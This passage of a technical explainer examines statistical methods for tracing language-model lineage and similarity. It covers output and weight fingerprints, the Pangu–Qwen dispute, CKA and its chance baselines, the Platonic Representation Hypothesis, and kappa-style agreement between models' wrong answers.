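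Some of this overlap has nothing to do with the prompt, since words like "the" rank highly almost everywhere. To estimate how much, *TokenPrint* compares the first model's list for one prompt with the second model's list for a different prompt. It then subtracts this mismatched score from the ordinary one to get an excess score. If two broken models rank the same 20 tokens highest whatever the prompt, their ordinary and mismatched scores are both 1, so their excess score is 0.

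This is a good control for degenerate failures, because they depend so little on the question. It wouldn't catch every breakdown, though. If two models could only repeat words from the prompt, their lists would change with the prompt, and their excess score would stay high.

*TokenPrint* then compares the scores of 32 models with what their developers have documented about them.

| Documented relationship | Pairs | Ordinary score | Excess score |
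|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Pairs of models that shared training data but no weights scored at least as high as pairs in which one developer had fine-tuned another's model. There were only three pairs of each kind, and the three same-data pairs were all Pythia models, which also share a tokenizer and a training recipe. But Cerebras-GPT, which was also trained on The Pile, showed the same pattern despite coming from a different organisation and using a different tokenizer. In a version of the test that uses the models' final outputs, its average excess score against Pythia was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship. A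 high score is therefore evidence of shared weights, shared data or both, but doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

After only 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had an excess score of 0.25 against each other, though a correct answer appeared among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of factual prompts. *TokenPrint* treats this as a sign that shared data contributes to the resemblance before the models become competent. Over the same period, one of the Pythia models never scored above 0.10 against Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen2.5-7B had finished training. Two barely trained models might resemble each other just because both have learned little except which words are common. Testing that would require comparing a barely trained Pythia model with another barely trained model that learned from different data.

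Finding a model's exact parent was harder than finding its family. *TokenPrint* tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' models on R1's outputs, and ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to each. The true base was in the top two every time but came first only once. In two cases, the candidate ranked above it was an instruction-tuned version of the same base. In another, it was a different R1 distillation, which had the same teacher as the tested model but a different base.

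A ranking always puts some candidate first, even when the true parent isn't on the list. When the researchers removed the base and its closest relatives, four of the five winners beat the runner-up by less than 1%. A lead this narrow may mean that the true parent is missing, but the researchers did not set a cutoff for rejecting every candidate because they would need a separate set of models to test it on. They don't claim that the method can identify an exact parent.

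*ErrorTrace* (Zang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's mistakes to identify its family. It maps the errors typical of each family and checks which family a suspect model's errors resemble, without needing the suspect's weights. Zang and colleagues report that it successfully tracked 34 fine-tuned, pruned and merged models. To interpret that result, an investigator also needs to know how often the method assigns a model to a family it doesn't belong to.

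### The Pangu dispute

Tests based on outputs are generally less reliable than those based on weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the many steps between a model's weights and its text, which discard information about the weights. Outputs, unlike stored weights, also vary with chance and settings. But weights can also be similar without common ancestry, and a dispute in 2025 depended on how often this happens.

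In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had said that it trained Pangu from scratch. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A developer can make such a model by copying parts of an ordinary model and training the result further, a technique called upcycling.

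The accusation relies on how widely the numbers in the models' attention matrices spread around their average (the standard deviation). Each layer contains four of these matrices, known as query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each one, which gave four curves per model showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves for each type of matrix.

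| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei replied that it had developed Pangu in-house and trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips, rather than further training another company's model. It said some of the code followed common open-source practices, with proper licences. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

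Two curves can correlate strongly just because both rise, so a correlation of 0.927 does not by itself prove common ancestry. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, have a correlation of 0.98. If the spread of attention weights tends to change with depth in the same way in most models, unrelated models will have high correlations too. Yoon and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared twelve models. Most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, well above the zero we would expect if the curves had nothing in common.

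Even so, the Pangu result stood out from that background. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some of Alibaba's own models resembled each other less than Pangu resembled Qwen-2.5 14B. The two models also had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. The accusation depends on these curves surviving further training, and they changed very little in documented cases of fine-tuning and upcycling. But twelve models make only 66 pairs, some of them related, which is too few to tell whether one unrelated pair in a hundred or one in ten thousand would reach 0.927.

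Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested the method more broadly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. It detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, which strongly supports the method in general and makes the accusation more credible. But this result doesn't show how many unrelated pairs score 0.927 or higher, because the benchmark's cutoff may be far from that value. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

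### A p-value for matching weights

Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, compares individual weights instead of summarising each matrix in one number. It usually starts with the embedding matrix, which holds a row of n numbers for each token in the vocabulary. As with the refusal vectors, a fine-tuned model should keep its base model's arrangement of positions in each row, while a model trained from its own random starting weights should have a different one.

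MDIR measures this in three steps:

- It takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculates the rotation that brings one model's rows as close as possible to the other's. (The rotation may include a reflection.)
- It looks for the reordering of positions that best matches this rotation, in case someone has shuffled them to hide the copying.
- It calculates a score, c, for how closely the rotation matches the reordering. A perfect match gives c = n.

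For a random rotation and a fixed reordering, c is typically between −2 and 2. MDIR, however, picks the best of all possible reorderings, of which there are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). It therefore multiplies the probability by n!, much as Wesolowsky multiplied by the number of pairs of students searched:

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

For a small model with n = 896, the correction factor n! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so c has to exceed 102 before p falls below 1. But related models can score far higher. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its tokenizer and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant. It reached 179.6 after 3.3 billion tokens and 325.9 after 12 billion, and the last score gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The score rose as the new embeddings gradually came to match the layers that the model had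 kept.

### What the null hypothesis assumes

The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are unrelated and that every rotation between them is therefore equally likely. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ is a bound on the probability of such a close match if that hypothesis is true, not the probability that the models are unrelated.

Zhang and Goldstein prove that all rotations are equally likely if one of the embedding matrices consists of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. That describes a model before training. For trained models, they argue that training shouldn't favour one rotation over another, because it changes weights to improve outputs, and rotating all of a model's internal representations together while adjusting its weights to compensate leaves its outputs unchanged. This argument holds exactly only for some training algorithms under ideal conditions, and only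 approximately for AdamW, a widely used algorithm that scales the change to each weight separately.

If that approximation failed badly, unrelated models might match more often than the formula allows. The chance of this is hard to quantify, but it is certainly greater than 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶, and so is the chance of a mistake such as testing the wrong file. The p-value therefore rules out luck only under the stated assumptions, which need separate evidence.

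Zhang and Goldstein tested one of the most important possible sources of false positives, shared training data, by training four small models from two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models with the same starting weights matched clearly. Models with different starting weights did not match significantly, even when trained on the same text. Shared data produced high scores in *TokenPrint* but no false positives here. Four models are too few to measure how often it might produce them.

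The experiment also shows that MDIR can identify two models as related even when no trained model was copied. Two developers who used the same software, architecture and random seed could start with identical weights, and MDIR would then count their models as related. The models would not have a common origin as defined earlier, since neither would descend from trained weights. This coincidence is unlikely for large commercial models, but an investigator should check for it before alleging theft.

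On LeaFBench, MDIR separated related from unrelated pairs of models perfectly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the rival method HuRef detected 94% of related pairs, and REEF detected 63%. MDIR's classifications were the same at every p-value threshold from 10⁻³ down to about 10⁻¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰.

### Ancestry without working behaviour

Tests based on weights can detect the ancestry of a model that no longer works. Zhang and Goldstein added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B and compared the damaged model with the original. At a noise level of 1, the noise is as large as the typical weight.

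| Noise level | MDIR score, as a share of the maximum | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 99.98% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 25.7% |

Guessing would get about 25% of the MMLU questions right, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer them by noise level 1. Its weights still matched the original almost perfectly, probably because random errors across thousands of rows largely cancel out. Stemma would have little chance of recognising this model, whether it guessed or produced unreadable text. If two unrelated models looped in the same words, that would not affect MDIR's result either, because MDIR never runs the models.

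Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) warn in *SELF* that when a lineage test runs the models, an accuser can inflate some similarity scores by choosing the inputs.

MDIR can sometimes also reveal how a developer reused a model. A comparison of SOLAR-10.7B with the smaller Mistral-7B showed that SOLAR's layers corresponded to Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, which agrees with what SOLAR's developers had published. A match this detailed is very hard to explain by similar training.

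MDIR can undo a simple reordering of positions, but a copier could hide the match in the embeddings by applying a more general rotation. The investigator would then have to examine other matrices, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises might still escape detection. Like the refusal-vector fingerprint, MDIR can't detect distillation into fresh weights. And when MDIR shows that three models are related, it can't yet establish which two are closest or what their common ancestor looked like.

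## Why can models look most alike inside on the problems they fail?

Tests based on weights can show that two models share an ancestor, but not whether they work alike. To study that, researchers usually run both models on the same inputs and compare their hidden representations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that the language models they compared were, on average, more alike inside on problems that most of them got wrong. We might instead expect two models to look most alike on the problems that both can solve.

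A shared failure could produce this result without any deeper similarity, because a few inputs can control the score that researchers use.

### What CKA measures

Usama and Chang's main score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Suppose a researcher gives n prompts to two models and records one hidden representation per prompt from each. The first model's representations form a table X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each position in the representation. The second model's form a table Y, which may have a different number of columns. The researcher shifts every column so that its average is 0, and then calculates:

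CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

This is linear CKA, the usual version. Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and the double bars denote a table's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Equivalently, CKA is the cosine similarity between two similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, one for each model. Each matrix has one number for every pair of prompts, and the number is high if the model represents the two prompts alike. CKA is therefore high when both models represent the same pairs of prompts alike.

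For example, two models might be given four prompts, two of them recipes and two football reports. The first model represents each recipe as 1 and each report as −1. The second represents each recipe as (0, 5) and each report as (0, −5). Their matrices of similarities between prompts differ only in scale, so CKA is 1. If the second model instead grouped the prompts by length, with one recipe and one report in each group, CKA would be 0.

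Rotating a model's representations or reordering their dimensions doesn't change its CKA score with another model. CKA can therefore detect similarities between models that started from separate random weights, which the refusal-vector fingerprint can't. For the same reason, a high CKA score by itself is weak evidence of inherited weights.

### One shared direction

In a hypothetical example, two unrelated models receive 10,000 prompts, half of which make both models loop. A researcher records a representation from late in each output. In both models, one direction has a value of +1 for the prompts that caused looping and −1 for the rest, but the models have nothing else in common.

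Suppose this direction contributes a part with norm 3 to each similarity matrix, everything else contributes a part with norm 1, and the parts don't overlap. The shared parts multiply to 3 × 3 = 9. Each whole matrix has a norm of √(3² + 1²), or √10. So:

CKA = 9/(√10 × √10) = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9

If the researcher removed the shared direction, CKA would fall to 0. The models share only the set of prompts they fail on, so it would be a mistake to read a score of 0.9 as evidence that they organise information in nearly the same way.

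CKA would still be high if the direction dominated less strongly. It would be 0.8 if the direction's part of each matrix had twice the norm of everything else, and 0.5 if the two norms were equal.

The shared direction also doesn't have to account for most of the variation in the representations. Suppose the unrelated part is spread evenly over 100 directions, each with a variance of 0.1, for a total of 10. If the shared direction has a variance of 3, it accounts for only 23% of the total variance. But CKA squares the variances, which gives large ones more weight. The shared direction then contributes 9 and the 100 unrelated directions together contribute 1, so CKA is 0.9.

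### Can a few inputs control the score?

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use a form of the equation that makes this explicit. It splits each model's representations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²/(√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the first model's component i, and uᵢ lists each input's position along that component, rescaled to length 1. The second model's equivalents are μⱼ and vⱼ. When the first component dominates in both models, CKA is close to (u₁ · v₁)², so it depends almost entirely on that one pair of components.

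Nguyen and colleagues studied image classifiers in which long runs of consecutive layers had very high CKA with each other. In these layers, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and it was dominated by a few images whose values on it were orders of magnitude above the median. In one network, those images had blue backgrounds, and a plain blue square activated the layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

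The researchers then left out the 10% of images with the largest values and recalculated CKA. The blocks of similar layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% of the images was enough.

This is good evidence that a few inputs can account for a high CKA score, but it comes from comparing layers within a single network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architecture from different random weights, images with white backgrounds dominated instead of those with blue backgrounds, and the two networks' layers were very dissimilar. The looping example requires the same inputs to dominate in both models. That seems more plausible for prompts that break almost any model than for images whose background colour happened to dominate in one network.

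High CKA doesn't show that two layers compute the same thing. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that each layer in a high-CKA block still transforms its input nonlinearly.

Some language models have dominant directions. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of GPT-2. Explaining the same share in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B takes hundreds of components. A CKA score for two models with dominant directions may depend on very little of what they represent.

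Unrelated models might even share a dominant direction. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found positions with extreme values in the last layer of many language models, and traced them to the models' tendency to predict frequent words. When the researchers kept only these positions, the models predicted just a few very common tokens. A model that is no longer following its task might well fall back on such words, but these results don't show whether the positions mark the prompts a model fails on.

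A few inputs can also hide the similarity between two models. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of representations with a copy in which 2% of the points had been changed. As the changes grew, CKA fell almost to 0, even though the other 98% were identical. Two closely related models could therefore have a low CKA score because they broke down differently on a few prompts.

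### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang compared 16 language models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 200 problems from each of four collections: mathematical word problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday situations to complete (HellaSwag). For each problem, they recorded each model's representations at the last token of the prompt, before it began its answer.

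The main analysis uses the 14 smaller models, which make 91 pairs. Usama and Chang call a problem hard if no more than four of the 14 solved it, and easy if at least ten did. There were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. The average CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed almost the same gap (0.901 and 0.839).

The researchers also sorted the problems separately for each pair of models by how the two had answered. These scores come from the middle layers.

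| Problems on which the two models were | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both right | 0.897 |

The two models' internal similarity, measured by CKA, was higher on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906). This is evidence against the idea that models look alike inside simply because they are about to give the same answer.

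The pattern did not hold in every subject. Similarity was 0.110 higher on hard science questions than on easy ones, and 0.084 higher on hard questions about misconceptions. For everyday situations, the gap was a negligible 0.007. In mathematics, similarity was lower on hard problems (about 0.76) than on easy ones (about 0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas science questions can be answered correctly in many ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing.

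They also propose a cause for the general pattern. When a model can solve a problem, its attention heads may concentrate on a few tokens, which differ from model to model. When it can't, the heads may spread their attention over the whole prompt, so every model takes something like an average of the same text, and the averages look alike.

In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. Squaring these gives 0.17 to 0.23, so difficulty and the spread of attention share about a fifth of their variance.

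Usama and Chang also compared the models with untrained copies with random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, so training had made the models less alike. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the architecture and the inputs, since almost any network of this kind will represent two nearly identical prompts in nearly the same way.

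### What might explain the gap

The looping example doesn't explain these scores as it stands. If both models fail every problem in a set, a direction that marks failure has the same value on all of them, and CKA removes it by subtracting the average. A shared direction can raise CKA within the set only if its value varies among the failed problems. It might track how badly each problem confused the models, or a property of the problems unrelated to failure.

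The subject of the problems may be one reason. Mathematical word problems look very different from half-finished stories, so any two models will probably separate them. Suppose that one direction separates mathematics from everything else, and that it gives a CKA of 0.9 in a set that is half mathematics. In a set that is only a tenth mathematics, the same direction varies much less, and CKA falls to about 0.54, even though neither model has changed how it represents any problem.

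The hard and easy sets may therefore differ because they contain different mixtures of subjects. The results for single subjects give this some support, since the simple average of the four gaps is only about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when Usama and Chang pooled the subjects. But different mixtures can't explain the gaps of 0.110 within science and 0.084 within misconceptions.

The attention explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is correlational, as Usama and Chang acknowledge. Prompt length could produce the same correlation. Usama and Chang measured the spread of attention by its entropy, −Σ a log a, where each a is the share of attention that goes to one token. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of 4.6 over 100 tokens and 6.0 over 400. If harder problems tend to be longer, models' attention on them will look more diffuse even if difficulty has no effect on it. A better test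 would be to force a model to spread its attention on easy problems and check whether its similarity to other models rises.

A wrong answer also isn't necessarily a degenerate failure, since most of these models may have given coherent but false answers. Degenerate failure is more plausible for the four base models that Usama and Chang tested, which had no training in following instructions. Their CKA was 0.962 on problems that all four failed and 0.827 on problems that all four solved. Usama and Chang attribute the base models' lower accuracy to the difficulty of extracting structured answers from them, so some of the models' failures may be invalid outputs rather than mistakes about the problem.

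The researchers also measured neighbour overlap, and the result counts against a single dominant direction. For a given problem, this measure finds the few other problems that each model represents as most similar, then calculates the share that the two models have in common. It was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. A direction that only divided the problems into two large groups would hardly affect this measure, since it wouldn't determine which problems within a group are closest. The models must share some finer structure on hard problems, even if that structure comes from the wording of the prompts.

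Studies of image classifiers suggest that how alike models look depends heavily on the measure used. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared models on images they classified differently. Three measures that use the whole arrangement of inputs gave higher similarity scores on these images than on images the models agreed about, while a measure based on neighbours gave moderately lower scores. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that three classifiers were all correct on 68.3% of images whose neighbour overlap was at least 0.40, but on only 24.1% of images whose overlap was below 0.10.

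Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the models fail through a common mechanism. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict a model's mistakes from its representations, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the representation that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. The models' representations thus share a little information about which problems they will fail, but that information has very little effect on their answers.

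### How much similarity to expect by chance

Two sets of random numbers can have a high CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that uncorrected CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated representations, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA on a few hundred problems at a time, and the representations in language models of this size have thousands of dimensions.

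*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds that both this effect of width and a model's depth can make larger models look more similar than they are. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while models with 32 and 40 layers give 1,280, so the deeper pair will tend to score higher by chance.

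Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs. Normally, a researcher compares the two models' representations of the same prompt. Gröger and colleagues keep one model's representations in place and put the other's in random order, so that its representation of a recipe might line up with the first model's representation of a football report. Any similarity that remains comes from the shape of the data and not from agreement about particular prompts. They repeat this many times, using the same random order for every layer, and record the highest score across layers each time. The cutoff τ is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

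calibrated score = (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the cutoff is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the cutoff is 0.5. When Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to independent random numbers, the raw scores rose with width and depth while the calibrated scores stayed near zero.

For a single pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling has an exact formula, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give as:

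average CKA after shuffling = √(D₁ × D₂)/(n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the two models' effective dimensions. For variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It equals 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

In the looping example, the unrelated part of each model has an effective dimension of 100. With 10,000 prompts, two such parts would score about 0.01 by chance, which is close enough to the 0 assumed above. With 400 prompts they would score 0.25.

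The same calculation gives a reason for caution about Usama and Chang's gap. If the models' effective dimension were 100 throughout, the chance level would be 0.50 for the 201 hard problems and 0.45 for the 224 easy ones. The true levels could be far lower, particularly if a few directions dominate, and the effective dimension may differ between hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang found that the gap was too large to be a random fluctuation, but their test doesn't measure how much of either score a shuffled comparison would also produce. Their neighbour overlap is safer in this respect, because its chance level is only 2% or 3% for a list of five neighbours and doesn't depend on a model's width.

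### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance similarity also matters for the larger claim, made in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough network will recover that world from either.

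Huh and colleagues argue that networks that can do more tasks have fewer ways to differ, because fewer representations are adequate for a thousand tasks than for one. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. In a comparison of 78 image models, the more capable ones had more similar representations than the less capable ones did.

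Usama and Chang's finding that their models were most alike where they were weak doesn't necessarily contradict Huh and colleagues' claim that models become more alike as they improve, because the two involve different comparisons. Huh and colleagues compare strong models with weak ones on the same inputs, whereas Usama and Chang compare hard problems with easy ones for the same models. Models can become more alike as they improve and still be most alike on whatever they can't yet do. Usama and Chang say that their results limit the hypothesis without refuting it.

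Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis itself by comparing language models with image models, in 204 pairs, on 1,024 pictures and their captions. They then calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
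| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance, like CKA, depends on the whole arrangement of inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears after calibration, and that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The qualifier "largely" is important because a correlation of 0.45 is still some way above zero.

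Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that neighbour overlap was the measure Huh and colleagues originally relied on. The trend they reported remains almost unchanged after calibration.

Shi and colleagues also dispute that the global trend disappears after calibration. When researchers calibrate the highest score across all layers, the cutoff depends mainly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the models agree. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, this calibration can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three models. When they instead calibrated the scores at a fixed layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families they examined. They consider global convergence an open question.

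*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers different evidence for global convergence. For each model, the researchers find the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, then count the links that two models share. More capable models shared more links, even after calibration, but agreed much less on how long the links were. This may be less of an advance on neighbour overlap than it appears, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in their own comparison joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

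Others think even the neighbour result is weaker than it looks. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with far more inputs. With 1,024 pairs, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours was 0.135. With 15 million, it fell to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the image model now chose cars in the same pose, while the language model chose captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only broad categories. The overlap fell partly because matching the ten nearest neighbours is a much stricter test among millions of inputs than among a thousand. It stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs.

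The best evidence that language models share more than broad categories comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on a similarity score. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden representation of "Germany" with another model's representation of "France", which they had rotated and rescaled. The transfer succeeded if the first model answered "Paris". Across 20 pairs of models and many kinds of fact, the median success rate was 41%. Using the first model's own representation of "France" succeeded 55% of the time, while random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

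A crude shared direction could not produce this result, because the transferred representation has to distinguish France from every other country. The researchers also fitted the rotation on one set of subjects and tested it on another. But they used only facts that both models could recall, so the experiment is evidence of shared structure where models succeed and doesn't help explain why they look alike on problems they fail.

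*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves the hypothesis for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from another. If each training example pairs two observations of the same scene, separately trained networks of this class learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Ordinary language models learn from parts of a single document instead, which LeCun gives as the reason they need such large scale to align with image models.

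### Why shuffling doesn't remove the looping example

Calibration does not expose the two models that share nothing except their loops, because they really do break on the same prompts.

Before shuffling, every prompt that broke the first model is paired with one that broke the second. Shuffling pairs each of those 5,000 prompts with a random prompt, and only about half of the random prompts broke the second model. The two directions then no longer match, so the similarity they produced disappears. The shuffled baseline is therefore low, while the observed score stays at 0.9.

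Each model has a total variance of 3 + 10 = 13, and the squared variances add up to 3² + 1² = 10. The effective dimension is therefore 13²/10, or 16.9, and the formula gives an average CKA after shuffling of 16.9/9,999, which is less than 0.002. With a baseline this small, the calibrated score still rounds to 0.90.

The loops reduce how much calibration subtracts. Without the shared direction, each model has an effective dimension of 100, and the baseline is 0.01. Adding a dominant direction lowers the effective dimension and the baseline with it. Shuffling therefore takes less away from the score when a breakdown dominates the representations more completely.

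The calibration correctly rejects the possibility that the two models' representations are unrelated, since the same prompts broke both models. But showing that the models work alike requires ruling out the possibility that they have nothing in common except which prompts broke them. Shuffling all the inputs can't test that, because it destroys the shared breakdown along with any other relationship between the models.

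The untrained networks are probably a real case of the same problem. Their neighbour overlap was 0.592, when chance would give about 0.01, so correcting for a shuffled baseline would remove very little of it. These networks have learned nothing, and their overlap is high because they received the same prompts.

Neighbour overlap gives some protection in the looping example, but not in every case. With 10,000 prompts, a prompt's ten nearest neighbours in two unrelated models overlap by 0.1% on average. If both models place all of a looping prompt's neighbours among the other looping prompts, and likewise for healthy prompts, the overlap is still only 0.2%. But suppose the prompts come from 500 templates, with 20 prompts each, and both models get stuck repeating the template's wording. Each prompt's ten neighbours would then come from the same 19 prompts in both models, and the overlap would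 be about 53%, even though the models had only copied their input.

Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees fail for grouped inputs, which require a restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact. In the looping example, that means shuffling the broken prompts and the healthy prompts separately.

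## Do shared wrong answers show shared limits of ability?

Usama and Chang's models looked most alike internally on problems they failed, but many comparisons of models use only their answers. Shared wrong answers on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for testing models, may not show that two models lack the same knowledge or skill. Graders often give zero marks for both mistaken answers and unreadable ones, so two models can fail the same questions just because both broke down on them.

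### Agreement beyond chance

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions anyway, because both will be right on about 81% of them. Researchers correct for this with a score usually called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the models kept their accuracies, a₁ and a₂, but made their errors independently. It equals a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Kappa is 0 if observed agreement equals expected agreement and 1 if the models always agree.

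In a hypothetical example, two models take a 100-question test. Neither gives a readable answer to the first 40 questions, perhaps because those questions are long and both models reach their length limit. On the other 60, each model is right half the time, independently of the other.

If the grader marks unreadable answers as wrong, each model scores 30%. The models agree on all 40 breakdowns and on half of the other 60 questions, so observed agreement is 0.70. Agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.42, or 0.29, which suggests that the models share some strengths and weaknesses. On the 60 questions they answered, however, observed and expected agreement are both 0.50 and kappa is 0, so the apparent similarity comes entirely from the 40 shared breakdowns.

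Breakdowns can also make models look less alike than they are. If each model had broken down on a different 40 questions and answered half of the rest correctly, kappa would have been −0.19.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out another flaw in this kind of kappa, which is that it ignores what the wrong answers are. Two models that are wrong on every question count as agreeing completely, even if they never give the same answer. (Strictly, kappa is then 0/0, because expected agreement is also 1.) Their alternative, called CAPA, counts two models as agreeing only to the extent that they favour the same option. CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but it is easier to follow when each model simply picks one. For questions with four options, expected agreement is then:

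a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

The 3 is there because, as in Wesolowsky's exams, random choices among three wrong options match a third of the time.

This kind of measure detects specific errors better, but it is even more sensitive to how the grader treats unreadable answers. The table applies it to the hypothetical test, assuming wrong answers on the other 60 questions are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

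| Treatment of the 40 shared breakdowns | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the same wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| The models gave different wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Left out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

A grading program that replaces every unreadable answer with the same label, such as "none", would produce the first row without anyone having chosen it.

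### Agreement on the wrong option

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, to reduce the effect of distillation and further training. The models agreed more than their accuracies predicted, and the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores.

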